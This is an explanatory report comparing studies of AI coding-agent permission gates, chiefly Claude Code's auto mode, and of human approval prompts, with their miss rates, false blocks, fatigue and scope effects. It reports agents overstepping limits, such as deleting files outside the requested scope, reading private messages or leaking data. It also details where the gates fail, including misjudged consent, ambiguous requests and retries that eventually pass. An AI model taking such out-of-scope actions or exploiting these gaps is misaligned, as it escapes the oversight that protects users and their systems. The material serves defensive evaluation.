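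Anthropic's March 2026 results come from testing the gate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Safe calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The 52 actions come only from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The gate may be worse at catching those.

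The second stage can only turn blocks into approvals. Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 actions, the second stage removes about 8,090 false blocks and adds about 10 missed hazards, or about 780 fewer false blocks for each extra miss. It is worth using at the 99-to-1 cost ratio used earlier, but not if a missed hazard is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block.

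The gate would catch 83 of the 100 dangerous actions but also block about 400 safe ones, so about 83% of its blocks would still be false, far more than a 5% false discovery rate would allow. If errors are independent, a session with 200 checked safe actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false block. With the first stage alone, it would have 17 false blocks on average.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no rewording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

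### What people approve

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the gate replaces. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every command. Few people seem to review commands that carefully.

Manual approval was still Claude Code's default in March. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most paid plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and newer versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). By August users were approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do read some requests.

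A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

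Anthropic also ran a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

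Fatigue explains only part of this, since even early in a session the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The testers would also have added little as a second check behind the gate. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

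Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the study probably makes the gate look better than it is. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The commands were obviously dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. A gate that blocked everything would also have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false-block rate from the study.

Anthropic's data from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions may not be typical.

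People did much better in an independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these out-of-scope actions.

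Yan's participants had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, and seven of them were for actions the participants hadn't asked for. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command in a stream of ordinary ones. Some of Yan's seven actions were also fairly harmless, such as a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group approved.

A second group in Yan's study used a model that let eight actions through and referred the other ten to participants. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of the seven. Automatically blocking all ten would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the tasks required.

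### How interruptions cause missed hazards

When a person makes the final decision, a test's power depends on its threshold, its evidence and how many prompts that person has already seen. Each unnecessary prompt stops safe work until the person responds, and it may also make them more likely to miss the next hazard.

Suppose a gate uses only the strict first stage and asks the user about every action it flags. It would interrupt the user for 85 of every 1,000 safe actions. It would flag 93.4% of overeager actions, but if the user refused only 5% of those, as the tired testers did, fewer than 5% of all overeager actions would be stopped. With both stages, the gate would interrupt the user for only four of every 1,000 safe actions. It would flag fewer overeager actions, 83%, but if a fresher user refused 17% of those, about 14% of the total would be stopped, more than with the first stage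 alone. If the two-stage gate refused flagged actions itself, without asking, it would stop 83%.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending this reviewer all 125 deliberately difficult actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest-looking 64% of actions let 42% through. This result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, and Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even at the start. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) still lists the decline in working developers' attention as a hypothesis to test.

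### When the request is ambiguous

Auto mode did far worse in an independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine system maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale branches. Many requests leave some doubt about which items the user means, and the right items sit alongside similar ones that the agent must not touch. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%), and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones, or 19.8%.

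The gate blocked 19% of the unsafe actions and 20% of the safe ones, about the same as blocking one action in five at random. This is partly because 93 of the 253 actions were of a kind that auto mode doesn't send to its classifier. But among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier still missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. When requests concerned higher-impact systems, the gate was stricter but not much more accurate. Its false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%, while its miss rate fell only from 88% to 75%.

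In a follow-up study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on a newer version of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. The gates missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions respectively. The study found a likely cause: 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership.

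Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and reran the gates on the same actions. The original miss rates in the table differ slightly from those above because the gates don't always give the same result for the same action.

| Gate | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Safe actions blocked, original request | Safe actions blocked, scope stated |
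|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Changing a gate's threshold trades false blocks against missed hazards, but stating the scope reduced both. Using a stronger model as Claude Code's classifier cut misses from ten of 24 to one, but only because the model often declined to answer, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 safe actions, the stronger model raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

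When the requests stated the scope from the start, none of the three agents attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. This is probably a best case, because the added statements came from the answer key and were always complete and correct, while users' instructions often aren't.

Some of Codex's remaining misses resemble the cost-based decisions described earlier. In one run, its gate rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky and approved 16 of them, nearly always mentioning that the action was small or reversible. Yang and colleagues count these approvals as errors because the request had ruled out the actions.

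### Why the results differ

| Test of auto mode | Hazards tested | Hazards missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March | Artificial data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous maintenance requests | 81% | 19.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same requests, newer version | 54% | 37% |

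The tests mostly differ in what makes an action hazardous. Sending passwords to a stranger looks dangerous whoever asked for it, but cancelling a job is dangerous only if it is the wrong job, and the command alone may not show whether it is. The safe actions also differ, since Anthropic's were ordinary work and AmPermBench's closely resemble the unsafe ones. Ji and colleagues say their figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because the workloads are so different.

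An operator whose users give precise instructions for routine coding could reasonably start from Anthropic's figures, but one whose agents clean up shared systems on vague instructions should expect figures closer to AmPermBench's.

### What protections do to finished work

A false-block rate doesn't show how much work is lost. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured lost work using 23 coding tasks that contained planted malicious material. They ran the tasks on six coding agents with various protections switched on and off, then counted how many checks the finished work passed and how many goals the attacker achieved.

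| Protection | Work checks passed, without → with | Attacker's aims achieved, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | 91% → 66% | 57% → 1% |
| Read-only mode | 70% → 36% | 8% → 1% |
| Only listed commands allowed | 99% → 98% | 98% → 50% |
| Listed commands forbidden | 95% → 99.8% | 42% → 1% |
| A model reviews permission requests | 95% → 77% | 96% → 29% |

Both tasks used to test cutting off the network needed network access, which accounts for 161 of the 162 checks lost. Forbidding certain commands improved the work, because some successful attacks had spoiled it, for instance by putting secret keys in a report. A missed hazard can therefore spoil the agent's task as well as breach security.

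The effect of reviewing permission requests varied widely between agents, although all six ran on the same language model. Qwen Code's pass rate on checks was 45 percentage points lower with the reviewer than without, while Claude Code's was slightly higher. How an agent handles approval seems to matter as much as how strict the reviewer is.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Ajar* that, on ordinary tasks with no attack under way, auto mode reduced task completion from 92.4% to 89.0% and refused 1.3% to 2.5% of the calls that were legitimate for the task. It also allowed 30% of unnecessary calls, weighted by how much harm each could do, while four research systems allowed only 8% to 11%. Of those four, AC4A reduced task completion by 35 percentage points, but Progent didn't reduce it at all, so a stricter system doesn't necessarily complete fewer tasks. An unnecessary call isn't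 always unsafe, though, and Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on calls that its agent made.

### Making each mistake cheaper

If every false block ended the session, more than half of the 200-action sessions above would fail. Because auto mode lets the agent try another way, the 200-action sessions would average fewer than one retry each.

Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to pass. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time. This is a reason for auto mode's limit of three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Once a limit is reached, auto mode ends the run if no user is present to take over.

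Safe work should rarely reach these limits. If false blocks are independent, the chance that three given safe actions in a row are all blocked is about 1 in 16 million, and it takes about 5,000 checked safe actions to accumulate twenty false blocks. The real chance of three in a row is probably much higher, because a classifier that wrongly blocks one command is likely to block similar ones.

Making actions reversible reduces the harm from a missed hazard. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each shell command in a sandbox and records its effects. A language model then compares those effects with the task, which can expose problems that aren't clear from the command's text. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. If being able to undo mistakes reduced the harm from a missed hazard from 99 times that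 of a false block to nine times, the break-even probability for blocking would rise from 1% to 10%, and the gate could block far less often. But some actions can't be undone, such as leaking a password or sending a message.

Anthropic has banned a few such categories of action outright. It designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, and administrators can add bans that apply even when a user asks for the action. Under a ban, the classifier still has to recognise that an action is covered, but it no longer has to judge whether the user consented, which is what it most often gets wrong. A ban also blocks every legitimate use, so it makes sense only where those are rare or a person can easily do the job by hand.

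Users rarely choose to ban an agent's actions outright. A third group in Yan's study could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall, the group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, a smaller share than either of the other groups. Bans will probably have to come from developers and administrators.
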